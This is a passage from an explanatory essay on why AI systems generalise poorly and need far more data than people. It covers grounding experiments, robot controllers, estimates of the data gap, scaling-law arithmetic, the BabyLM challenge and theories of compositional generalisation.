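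The likely explanation is that the two studies looked at different things. The rotation study examined only the directions inside a model that make it more likely to produce a particular word or label. This limited it to the parts of vision that have names, and most poses of a car have no name. Text and vision may well share a structure for things that have names and differ on the rest.

The subject of the training text also seems to matter. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) trained a small text model, with 109 million adjustable connections, on the captions of 940 million web images. The model scored 0.184 on alignment with vision models, against 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model about 660 times larger. But the small model was also trained to predict abstract representations instead of the next word, so the captions may not fully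 explain its higher score.

### What pictures add

If text leaves a gap in sensorimotor knowledge, training on images should fill at least the visual part. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* with 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. One asks which fruit has the roughest skin, and another asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back. The questions came without pictures, so text-only models could answer them.

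Yang and colleagues then compared four language models with image-and-text models built on top of them. Training on images raised the average score by only 2.32 percentage points. The best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, while people scored 86%.

Qwen-Max, a text-only model, scored 87.9% on the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, almost the same as the human score of 88%. It cannot taste or touch anything, but people have written a great deal about which foods are bitter and which surfaces are rough. On the visual questions it scored 61%, the highest of any model tested but far below the human score of 85%.

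The models did worst on the visual questions even though some of them had trained on images, probably because many of these questions require mentally transforming something. One example is cutting the figure 3 in half horizontally and saying which way the opening of the lower part faces. (It faces left; Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "up".) The questions about taste and smell mostly require comparing familiar things. Yang and colleagues mention this difference as a possible explanation, and it fits their finding that models did better on colour than on shapes and bodies. The missing ability was closer to physical prediction than to knowledge of how things look.

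Further training on some of the questions helped more than image training did. It raised GPT-4o mini's score on the held-out questions from 58% to 79%, although the Qwen2 models didn't improve significantly. Even then, GPT-4o mini averaged only 67% on the three hardest visual topics, against 91% for people. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The comparison within pairs is more useful, because it isolates what a particular kind of image training added. But that training used still pictures with text, which contain little information about movement or handling, so the result doesn't show that richer sensory experience would be equally useless.

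### How a word becomes linked to a scene

These scores don't show how a network connects a word to the thing it stands for. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) observed such a connection forming. They trained small networks on transcripts of conversations with young children, which include both speech and notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech. The network therefore had to learn any connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech, just as it would for "book" and "horse".

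In a typical test, the notes say that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The network has to predict the next word. Wu and colleagues measured its surprisal, which rises as the network gives the correct word a lower probability. They then replaced the book in the notes with another object, such as a toy, and measured surprisal again. They did this for 100 common nouns.

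During training, surprisal kept falling when the scene matched the word, but soon levelled off when it didn't. At first, the gap in surprisal was largest for words whose two tokens had often appeared near each other in training. Later this relationship weakened while the gap kept growing, which suggests that the network had learned more than which tokens occur together.

Wu and colleagues also located the connection within the network. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. In a 12-layer network, the scene had the most influence on the predicted word in layers 7 to 9. A few heads in the middle layers, which Wu and colleagues call aggregate heads, carried information from the scene's "book" to the position just before the spoken "book". Switching off these heads, about seven on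 average, raised surprisal from 4.77 to 5.62, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it at 4.76. Another group of heads in earlier layers collected information at the scene's token, but switching those off did not worsen the prediction.

The "scene" in this experiment was itself text, so the network had only linked one set of symbols to another, a weakness Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs, processed by a vision network trained only on images. The effect was smaller but followed the same pattern. Switching off the aggregate heads raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 for random heads. Linking words to photographs is much closer to what the octopus lacked, the ability to connect "coconut" with a coconut in front of it, but it involves no knowledge of what a coconut weighs or what happens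 when someone drops it.

In the same experiment, an older type of recurrent network did not form the link at all, which Wu and colleagues attribute to its inability to look back at a particular earlier item. Recurrent networks also failed the "jump" test of recombination, so this inability might have contributed to both failures. It can't be the whole explanation, because transformers can look back in this way and can still fail on new combinations when they have to answer in one step.

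### Physical skill in 2026

A chatbot can explain in detail what happens when a glass falls off a table, including the path it takes and the stress that breaks it, but that does not mean AI can handle a glass. Wenhui Daily reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, told the World Robot Conference in August 2026 that weak generalisation was the biggest bottleneck for robots. He has an interest in saying this because he is building models to fix the problem, but recent measurements are consistent with his claim.

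Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested six image-and-text models by giving them pictures and text that disagreed. Suppose a blurred photograph seems to show five apples and the caption says four. A sensible observer would rely more on the caption as the photograph got blurrier, and a formula gives the ideal adjustment. The models adjusted in the right direction, but by only 11 to 82% of the ideal amount, and many of their answers copied the text. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that one reason for such failures may be the difficulty of translating between visual and linguistic representations. They found that models whose two representations matched better made fewer errors, though this is only a correlation.

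Xie and Alanwar also tested two families of robot controllers, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. In one scene, the objects allowed several tasks and only the instruction identified the right one. The first controller followed the instruction on 97% of trials. In other scenes, the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task, so the controller could learn to do it without reading the instruction. When it was then given an instruction for a different task, it followed that instruction on 0% of trials. A single controller trained on both kinds of scene did about the same, scoring 98% in the first kind and 0% in the second.

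The second controller, π0.5, followed the changed instruction on 28% of the same trials and completed neither task on 42%. How much a controller ignores a redundant instruction therefore depends on how its developers train it. Conversely, when Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag identifying the task to every training image, the controller never learned to use the tag, because the instruction was already enough to identify the task.

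These are failures of recombination in a system that can see and act. A known scene with a different instruction is a new combination, and the controller failed for much the same reason as the image networks that had seen each colour with only one shape: its training did not require it to treat the scene and the instruction as separate parts. Weak grounding might still make recombination worse in other systems, but a camera and an arm are not enough to make a system recombine what it has learned.

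## How much more data machines need than people

By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million words. Patel reaches this figure in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) by assuming 2,000 words an hour, which gives that total over 18 years at a little over 15 waking hours a day. He puts the training data of leading language models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a million-fold.

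A ratio of a million is near the top of what these numbers allow. For 200 million words, ten trillion tokens would give a ratio of only 50,000, and reaching a million would take 200 trillion. Words and tokens differ slightly. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) count about 13 million tokens in 10 million words, so 200 million words make about 260 million tokens. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong lists the amount of training data for several models that anyone can download, from about 15 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout.

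The table shows how many tokens a model gets for each token a person gets.

| Person | Model with 15 trillion tokens | Model with 40 trillion | Model with 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 200 million words | 58,000 | 150,000 | 770,000 |
| Child of about 12, 100 million words | 120,000 | 310,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates of how many words children hear are uncertain too. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded one child who heard about 10 million words a year, close to Patel's rate, but they describe that child's home as very rich in language. The LessWrong essay cites an estimate of only a few million words a year for children under four. The gap between machines and a child in a quieter home might therefore be two or three times as large as the table shows.

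A bigger problem is that the data gap is meant to compare learners of similar skill. A model can explain tax law in Portuguese and then debug a database, which no 18-year-old can do. It would therefore need less than its whole training set to match an 18-year-old, but dividing the model's total data by the person's doesn't show how much less.

### Counting what children see

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who has long argued that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, thinks a four-year-old has received about as much data as a typical large model, if visual input is counted. In an interview reported by ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, he estimated that a child of that age has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which makes 115 terabytes in total. The model's training text is 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three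 bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100.

In 2024 LeCun had used a rate ten times higher, and the LessWrong essay corrects that older version. The essay uses recordings from guinea pig retinas, which suggest that each nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, where LeCun had assumed 80. A human eye has roughly a million fibres. Since both eyes see mostly the same scene, the essay adds only 20% for the second one. The result is 1.5 megabytes a second, so LeCun's newer figure is roughly right.

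At that rate, a child's eyes deliver about 300 terabytes by the age of 12. The essay compares this with 40 trillion tokens of text, which take up 80 terabytes at two bytes a token, so the child has received about 4 times as much. But text is predictable, so each token carries only about 4 bits of new information. Counting only that information reduces the text to 20 terabytes and raises the ratio to 15.

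The figure of 15 is probably too high, because the calculation removes predictable content from the text but not from most of the visual input. A child who looks at the same wall for ten minutes receives nearly a gigabyte and learns very little from it. The essay acknowledges that its total still includes this slower kind of repetition. The comparison also leaves out the pictures that companies now use in training, which would raise the machine's share.

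Patel counts sensory input in tokens instead, and estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood. At 100 billion, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens has received 400 times as much data as the person. Depending on how sensory input is counted, then, a person receives several times more data than a model or hundreds of times less. One reason for the difference is that a single image token covers a whole patch of a picture, and so holds many bits.

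A word count measures how much language a learner needs to learn language, while a count of sensory data measures how much experience of every kind a child needs to learn everything a child can do, including walking, catching a ball and recognising a grandmother. Most of that experience is useless for any one skill, just as 12 years of footage from a security camera in a French car park amounts to terabytes of data but contains almost nothing about French verbs.

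Patel's best argument against relying on sensory data is that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. Vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data, by one rough estimate in the comments on the LessWrong essay, so blind people go without nearly all of it. He adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. This is less convincing, because signing is also language and he doesn't count it.

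The example of blind people matters for the common-cause question because it tests one way that grounding could produce data efficiency. It makes it unlikely that the sheer quantity of visual data explains why children need trillions fewer words than machines. But a small amount of contact with the world, through touch, hearing and movement, could still explain most of the difference.

### A first education and each further skill

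A language model begins as a network with random connections, so it has to learn everything from its training data, starting with spelling. Evolution may give people part of this basic learning. Patel argues that the gap in data needs is harder to excuse after pretraining. A pretrained model seems to need something like a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while an educated adult doesn't.

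Patel's evidence is the industry that supplies training data. Firms such as Mercor and Surge advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce market research. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, grading rules and explanations of their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. He describes the result as "a billion grafts of carefully constructed examples".

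Companies may buy more than a model needs, because they want a product that works for every customer and have had little reason to economise when one trained model can serve them all. The model also makes the repeated attempts itself, while people supply only the task and the means of grading it, so the gap is much smaller when counted in tasks rather than attempts. Still, it is hard to see how evolution or eyesight could give people a head start in formatting Word documents, so Patel is probably right that this second gap needs another explanation.

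Poor recombination is an obvious candidate explanation, because tidying an old document mostly combines reading, editing and checking, all skills a pretrained model already has. The same evidence would also fit a learner that recombines skills well but is slow to make new learning permanent.

The LessWrong essay gives examples where models need hardly any more data than people do. A leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example, or use unfamiliar software after reading its documentation once. This learning is as fast as a person's, but it lasts only while the text stays in the model's context. Pretrained models therefore seem to learn quickly when a page of instructions is enough, but slowly when a skill takes practice.

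Patel says a teenager learns to drive with 20 hours of practice. He maintains that even counting all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more data. This claim can be checked against the mileages in the LessWrong essay. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software, which at 30 miles an hour is 330 million hours, or about 3,600 times the teenager's waking hours. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles on public roads come to about 70 times the teenager's waking hours.

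Neither figure is a count of training data, because Tesla probably doesn't train on every mile and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles. But Patel's range fits Tesla's figure much better than Waymo's.

In the discussion under the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison, in which a general-purpose learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours of driving practice. He argued that no existing program could drive after that. If one could, someone would already have done it, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla do. The essay's author agreed that some ideas are still missing, but thought that the size of the car's computer was also a major factor. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for a network with about 32 billion connections.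 A human brain has more than a thousand times as many.

### Would a larger model need less data?

A network's parameters are its adjustable connections. Patel estimates that the largest models have about 5 trillion, while the brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. On the crude assumption that a synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 20 times larger. Larger models learn more from each token, so people may need less data simply because their brains are bigger.

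A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 can test this idea. Researchers call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model the team trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the model's average surprisal per token on text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, because language can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^a is the loss added by having limited parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having limited data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated all five constants from training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the runs in 2024 and corrected the estimates.

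Training costs roughly N times D, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. At the best split, 1% more parameters lowers the loss by exactly as much as 1% more data. A 1% increase in N reduces the size penalty by about a% of itself, and a 1% increase in D reduces the data penalty by about b% of itself. The best split is therefore where

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

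The size penalty is then b/a times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + b/a) times the data penalty.

Suppose the company could now make the model infinitely large. The size penalty would vanish, so the loss would stay the same even if the data penalty grew by a factor of (1 + b/a). Since the data penalty depends on 1/D^b, the company could divide its data by

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The other three constants have dropped out, so the answer depends only on the exponents.

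| Estimate | a | b | 1 + b/a | Data saved by an infinitely large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.82 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 2.05 | 7.1-fold |

Patel's own figure is about 10-fold, so the check doesn't change his conclusion. A model 20 times larger, which is his estimate for the brain, would reduce the data needed only about four-fold. Even with the smallest gap in the first table, 58,000-fold, an infinitely large model would still need about 8,000 times as much data as an adult. Patel infers that people are on a different scaling curve.

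The LessWrong essay gives size a larger role in the explanation. It argues that a short life limits how much data an animal gets more than it limits how many synapses the animal has, so it makes sense for evolution to build a large brain that learns from little data. This may well be true, but by the formula, size accounts for only a small part of the gap.

The saving is much larger for a model that is small relative to its training data. Companies often train such models because they are cheap to run. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to the formula, an infinitely large model could match it with 55 times less data using the original constants, or about 170 times less using the corrected ones. Even 170 times less is still about 90 billion tokens, roughly 350 times what an adult has heard and read. If driving follows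 a similar law, though, the small computer in a Tesla could explain much of the car's need for data.

These calculations extrapolate the formula well beyond the evidence behind it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. A person's 260 million tokens are about a twentieth of the smallest amount they used, and nobody has trained a model that approaches infinite size.

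There is direct evidence that the formula, which implies that extra parameters always help at least a little, breaks down when data are scarce. Gülbahar and colleagues trained models with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, passing over each set of words ten times. The larger models always fitted their training text better. But with the smallest amounts of data, scores on some tests of new text stopped improving as the models grew and then fell, which is a sign that the models were memorising. The best size also depended on the test, as knowledge of things' properties, such as those of an animal, kept improving with size for longer than grammar did.

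So making a standard network as large as a brain and training it on only as many words as a child hears would probably not be enough. Some researchers have had success keeping oversized models from memorising by penalising strong connections far more than usual, which suggests that the obstacle lies at least partly in how people train large networks.

Loss is also a strange measure of human learning. People are worse at predicting the next token than language models were in 2022, so matching a person and a model on loss doesn't match them on understanding. The formula can show that adding parameters to today's designs won't close the gap, but not how much data a different design would need.

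Some of the gap may exist because new text has been plentiful, so developers have had little reason to get more out of each page. According to the LessWrong essay, training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. The essay also describes a 2025 method that finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one from the other. Adding the resulting documents to the training data gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more real text would have given. These savings are useful but tiny compared with a factor of 58,000, and the second method requires extra computation.

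### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers can give a model roughly as many words as a child gets and see what it learns, instead of comparing total word counts. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition, does this with limits of 100 million and 10 million words. Entrants may choose their own text or use the organisers' collection, which includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English.

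In 2025, the BabyLM Challenge added a limit on how many words a model could process in training, counting repeats. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that models in 2024 had done better with more passes over the same words, which favoured teams with more computing power and bore little resemblance to how children learn language. The limit is 1 billion words in the larger text-only track and 100 million in the smaller one, which usually means ten passes.

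The tests cover grammar, everyday knowledge and keeping track of which objects are in which box. Some check whether a model behaves as people do, for example when forming the past tense of an invented verb.

Many teams in 2025 presented the text in a deliberate order, such as from easy to hard, but the most effective entries changed the network's design or its training task. One winner was a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words throughout a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Another was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. In the 10-million-word track, the best entry on the language tests also filled in hidden words and changed which words it hid according to how well the model was already predicting them.

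Hiding words may help because it gets more exercises out of the same text. Predicting the next word gives a model the same exercise each time it returns to a sentence, while hiding different words can give it a new one on every pass. That would be a real but modest gain in data efficiency. Charpentier and colleagues mention entries that beat the baselines in the 10-million-word track and in a track where models could learn from a larger teacher, but not in the 100-million-word track. One of the text-only baselines was the previous year's winner.

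They also found that models of this size do not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the attention heads needed for such learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, about 10 to 20 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood. Large models' ability to pick up a notation from one example therefore seems to need more language than anyone ever gets. Training on text may not be the only way to acquire this ability, since Lake and Baroni's tiny transformer learned to work out word meanings from examples by practising on invented languages.

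*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps both word limits for the 2026 challenge and adds a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese. It merges the image-and-text track into the text tracks, partly because no image-and-text entry had beaten the baselines.

Gülbahar and colleagues have already published results at the same two limits. They varied how much a network computes without changing its number of parameters, by passing each token through the same block of connections repeatedly. With 10 million words and 16 passes through the block, their network averaged 46.2 on three tests, against 45.1 for the best standard network. On a different set of tests, the best 2025 entry in the 10-million-word track had a higher average than their network. The improvement of about one point suggests that extra computation can make up for some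 missing data, but far less than a factor of thousands.

### Learning from one child's home

BabyLM's text is already divided into words, which gives models a large head start over infants, who hear a continuous stream of sound. To find out whether a network could learn from what a single child hears, Raviv and colleagues, mostly at Princeton University, installed cameras and microphones in 15 homes. They recorded 12 to 14 hours a day for up to the first 1,000 days of each child's life. So far they have analysed recordings from eight children, which contain 6 to 27 million words per child.

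The researchers trained a separate network for each child, starting from random connections and playing the speech in the order the child heard it. One part of the network sorted the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting a fiftieth of a second. Another part learned to predict the next unit. The researchers counted a word as learned when the network could confidently predict its sounds on at least 15 occasions.

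The network for the child called Coral learned to distinguish 38 of 39 English speech sounds and acquired nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words within 24 months. Its vocabulary grew at about the same pace as Coral's. Across the eight children, the networks reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the corresponding child on average.

The close timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child, which partly fitted the networks to the children's pace. They estimated the children's comprehension after 16 months by extending a curve. They also replaced the noisy household recordings with clean artificial speech generated from transcripts, which removed one of the harder parts of an infant's task.

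The more informative result is that the network learned these words at all from about 20 million words of speech over two years. It needed to hear no more speech than the child did. But at the end of each day it also replayed speech from earlier days, and it needed 25 to 30 rounds a day in total, so it processed the equivalent of 500 to 600 million words. Raviv and colleagues compare the replay to the way a sleeping brain may replay the day's events. Unless children also replay what they hear, the network needed many times more exposure than they did.

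The network was also less robust than a child to hearing less speech. When the researchers gave it 30% of Coral's daily speech, about 2.6 hours, it learned only 80 of the 649 words, and with 10% it learned none. Thirty per cent of 10 million words a year is 3 million, roughly what some estimates give for an ordinary home, and children in ordinary homes learn to talk. Part of the drop comes from counting a word as learned only after 15 successful predictions, which rare words have fewer chances to reach. The rest may be a data gap that the speech-rich recordings had hidden.

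The study also used a different standard for the network than for the children. Parents reported which words their child understood, while the network only had to predict how a word would sound. It could have "spoon" on its list without any way of connecting the word to a spoon.

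## First candidate cause: missing assumptions about how the world is structured

If neural networks don't assume, as people do, that the world is built from separable parts, that would explain both why they recombine things poorly and why they need so much data. Someone who assumes this can learn about penguins and deserts separately and still recognise a penguin in a desert. Like the memoriser in the toy language, a learner that doesn't assume it fails on combinations it hasn't seen, and it needs a lot of data because there are so many combinations.

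### Thirty-seven prices instead of 10,000

Suppose a shop builds bicycles to order and offers ten frames, ten sets of wheels, ten saddles and ten handlebars, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible bicycles. A customer who assumes nothing about the prices can't use the price of one bicycle to predict the price of another, so even after 9,999 quotes, the last price could still be anything.

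A customer who knows that the price of a bicycle is the sum of the prices of its four parts needs far fewer quotations. She asks for the price of one basic bicycle and then changes one part at a time. Each part has nine alternatives, so she needs 1 + 4 × 9 = 37 quotations. If the basic bicycle costs £500, a better saddle adds £40 and a carbon frame adds £300, she knows that a bicycle with both costs £840, although nobody has quoted her that price. The 37 quotations must be chosen so that every option appears in at least one of them.

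The reduction grows quickly with the number of parts. Eight parts with ten options each allow 100 million different bicycles, but 73 quotations are enough. The ratio is about 1.4 million, close to the highest estimates of the data gap between machines and people. A missing assumption could therefore produce a gap of that size, though this doesn't show that one caused the actual gap.

The shortcut fails if the parts interact. Suppose the shop takes £100 off when a customer buys the carbon frame with the lightest wheels. The customer with 37 quotations will get that bicycle's price wrong. If every pair of options might have its own discount or surcharge, she also needs a quotation for each pair of changes to the basic bicycle. There are six pairs of parts and 9 × 9 = 81 ways to change both parts in each pair, so she needs 486 more quotations.

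| What can affect the price | Quotations needed |
|---|---|
| Each option separately | 37 |
| Also each pair of options | 523 |
| Also each set of three options | 3,439 |
| Also each complete combination of four | 10,000 |

The assumption that saves data is therefore that the world has parts and that these parts affect one another only in limited ways.

In 2023, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a network on almost exactly this kind of data in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*. The network had to draw two simple shapes from a description that gave the position, size and colour of each. During training, one shape always kept its standard form while the other varied, like a bicycle with one part changed at a time. The network reproduced the training pictures but failed on new pairings. A second network, which drew each shape separately and then laid one over the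 other, generalised to new pairings. The two networks were about the same size and trained on the same pictures, so the difference came from the assumption built into the second network.

Even the right assumption can't replace missing data. Wiedemer and colleagues prove that a network with the right rule for combining shapes will handle every new pairing, provided that training reveals each shape completely. They note that if one shape always covers the same part of another, the network never learns what the covered part looks like.

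### Every learner assumes something

Real networks do more than memorise. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) analysed kernel models, which are simplified neural networks with fixed internal features. Training them only adjusts how much each feature counts towards the answer. When an input has two components, such a model can memorise any answer for a pair it has seen. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that, for an unseen pair, it can only add a number for one component to a number for the other.

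This works for some tasks and makes others impossible. Suppose Anna and Ben are on one team, Carla and Dev are on another, and the model has to give a high score to teammates and a low score to opponents. If it hasn't seen the pairs below, each score is a sum:

Anna–Ben + Carla–Dev = Anna–Dev + Carla–Ben

Both sides add up the same four numbers, one for each person, so they are equal. But the left side should be higher, because it contains two pairs of teammates and the right side contains two pairs of opponents. The model therefore cannot get all four pairs right. It can learn who is taller, because it can give each person a number for height and compare two people's numbers.

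Lippl and Stachenfeld found that their theory also captured how several kinds of deep network behaved on tasks that a sum can solve. Even on these tasks, the networks sometimes relied on accidental patterns in the training data, or partly memorised their examples after finding the right rule.

This is a problem for the idea of a single missing assumption. The kernel model assumes that the world has separable parts, but this assumption suits prices and not teams. If each kind of structure needs its own assumption, a network could have one and lack another, and "missing assumptions" would refer to several deficits. People would then need either many assumptions or a way of choosing the right one for each task.

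### Swapping fragments that behave alike

A learner can also generalise by noticing that two fragments are interchangeable. Suppose it has seen that "Which river runs through the capital of France?" and "Which river runs through the city with the Eiffel Tower?" have the same answer. If it has also learned who the mayor of the capital of France is, it can swap the fragments to work out who the mayor of the city with the Eiffel Tower is.

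Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out the limits of this method. Their coverage principle is that a learner relying only on such swaps can answer a new question if a chain of swaps, each supported by the training data, connects that question to one the learner has seen. It cannot answer other questions, whatever its size or design.

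Chang and colleagues tested this on two-step questions made of meaningless symbols. The first two symbols determine a hidden intermediate answer, just as "capital" and "France" determine Paris. The intermediate answer and a third symbol then determine the final answer. They filled in the lookup table for each step at random, so that the two-step structure was the only regularity the network could use.

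For n symbols, they prove that the number of training examples the learner needs grows roughly as n^c, where

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and k is the number of shared questions it takes to convince the learner that two fragments are interchangeable. If one is enough, c is 2, and the need for data grows with the square of the number of symbols. If the learner needs many, c approaches 2.5. The measured value for GPT-2 networks trained from scratch was 2.26, so ten times as many symbols required about 180 times as much data. The exponent stayed the same when the researchers increased the network from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, a different network design, also fell within the predicted range.

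These results show that the limit still applies to a larger network, but they are weaker evidence for the missing-assumption hypothesis than they look. Much of the data requirement comes from the random tables. With 50 symbols, the questions use about 3,500 entries from the two tables. Each training example gives only one final answer, so even a learner with the two-step structure fully built in would need roughly 3,500 examples. The network needed about 20,000, out of some 61,000 possible combinations. Relying on swaps therefore made it need about six times as many examples, which is a real inefficiency but tiny compared with the data gap.

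Harder questions require more training data. The exponent was 2.58 for three-step questions, but fell to 1.76 when the network learned to write out the intermediate answers. Swapping also fails if one of the first two symbols directly affects the second step, because two fragments with the same intermediate answer are then no longer interchangeable. In that case the network didn't reach near-perfect accuracy under ordinary training, even with almost every combination in its training data. After extremely long training it reached 96%, but it still represented the same intermediate answer differently depending on the symbol that affected the second step.

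### Drawing a penguin in the desert

*Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* (Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument for the hypothesis. Suppose a learner has seen penguins only in snow and camels only in deserts. In one possible world, penguins in deserts look ordinary, while in another, penguins turn green when they leave the snow. Both worlds produce the same training images, so the learner cannot tell from the images alone which world it is in. It can get desert penguins right only if it already favours worlds of the first kind.

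Brady and colleagues assume that images arise in the following way:

image = contribution of concept 1 + contribution of concept 2 + … + limited interactions

The concepts might be a penguin and a desert, each described by a few numbers. The interactions are products of numbers that describe different concepts, limited to a certain complexity. In the bicycle shop example, this corresponds to restricting the set of discounts. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that, in such a world, a learner that understands the familiar combinations and assumes the right form can in principle work out the unfamiliar ones.

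How to give a network this assumption depends on whether it is a decoder, which turns a description into an image, or an encoder, which turns an image into a description. For a decoder, the assumption is simple. If the concepts don't interact, replacing the penguin with a camel must change the image in the same way whatever the background. Engineers can build this rule into the network or penalise violations during training. They can even apply it to unseen combinations, because they can describe a penguin in a desert without having a picture of one.

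An encoder has no equally simple rule. Adding 3 and 4 always gives 7, but recovering the 3 and the 4 from the 7 requires knowing which numbers were possible. Similarly, the right rule for an encoder depends on how real images vary, and the learner doesn't know how images of unseen combinations vary. Brady and colleagues prove that a correct encoder can respond to small changes around a given image in almost any way once the image has many more pixel values than the description has numbers (8,000 pixel values for 20 numbers is enough). Engineers therefore have no general pattern to impose in such cases.

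The experiment tested encoders on realistic computer-generated pictures of animals. Two encoders learned from labels, and a third learned by helping to reconstruct the pictures. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

| What was new in the test pictures | Accuracy on familiar combinations | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of animal and background | 99.8–100% | Below 0.01% with labels, 7.9% without |
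| The pairing of animal and surface texture | 99.9–100% | 53–65% |
| The pairing of two animals | 99.9–100% | 96–99.9% |

In the last row, the two animals never overlapped, so each pixel belonged to only one of them, and ordinary encoders performed almost perfectly. They had trouble when the concepts affected the same pixels. This is more evidence that the difficulty comes from how parts interact, rather than from a general inability to separate them.

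Brady and colleagues then used a decoder with the built-in assumption to help the encoder that had learned without labels. They tried two methods, replay and search, neither of which required more real images. In replay, the decoder draws new combinations of familiar animals and backgrounds, and the encoder is trained on the drawings. In search, the encoder produces a first description of a picture, the decoder draws it, and the program adjusts the description until the drawing matches the picture. Replay greatly improved accuracy on new backgrounds, and search improved it further. Search also helped with new textures, where replay wasn't possible because the network didn't represent an animal and its texture separately.

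In this experiment, one assumption both improved recombination and reduced the data needed. The learner no longer needed pictures of every combination, but nobody tested whether it needed fewer pictures to learn what a penguin looks like. The theory concerns images and one class of image generators, so it doesn't transfer directly to language models. Decoders with a looser design also generalised, which suggests that a network doesn't need exactly the assumption in the theory.

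### Are the two limitations one by definition?

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He measures this efficiency over a given range of tasks, taking into account how different they are from what the system has met before. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can produce it with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge. He based the ARC puzzles on this definition of intelligence.

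The definition seems to merge two of the three limitations, since it makes generalisation and data efficiency aspects of one quantity. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) goes further and argues that, on a definition like this, a more intelligent system is automatically more general. But Chollet treats the range of tasks as separate from efficiency within that range, so a system could learn very efficiently over a narrow range.

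A single score can also reflect different deficits. Suppose one customer knows that bicycle prices are sums but has to hear each price 100 times to remember it, so she needs 3,700 quotations. Another remembers each price after hearing it once but doesn't know that prices are sums, so he needs 10,000. Curing her bad memory would cut her total to 37 without changing her ability to recombine, which was already perfect. Poor recombination makes a learner need more data, but so can other deficits, such as bad memory. Poor recombination and data inefficiency are therefore distinct limitations, even if one number measures both.

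Chollet's own comparison with physical fitness supports this reading. He says that tests of running, swimming and throwing would all correlate, but that fitness doesn't reduce to a single factor such as muscle mass. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, although he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

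### What people know before they start

Chollet thinks that people learn efficiently because they are born with assumptions about the world. He relies on a theory from developmental psychology, Core Knowledge, which lists four kinds:

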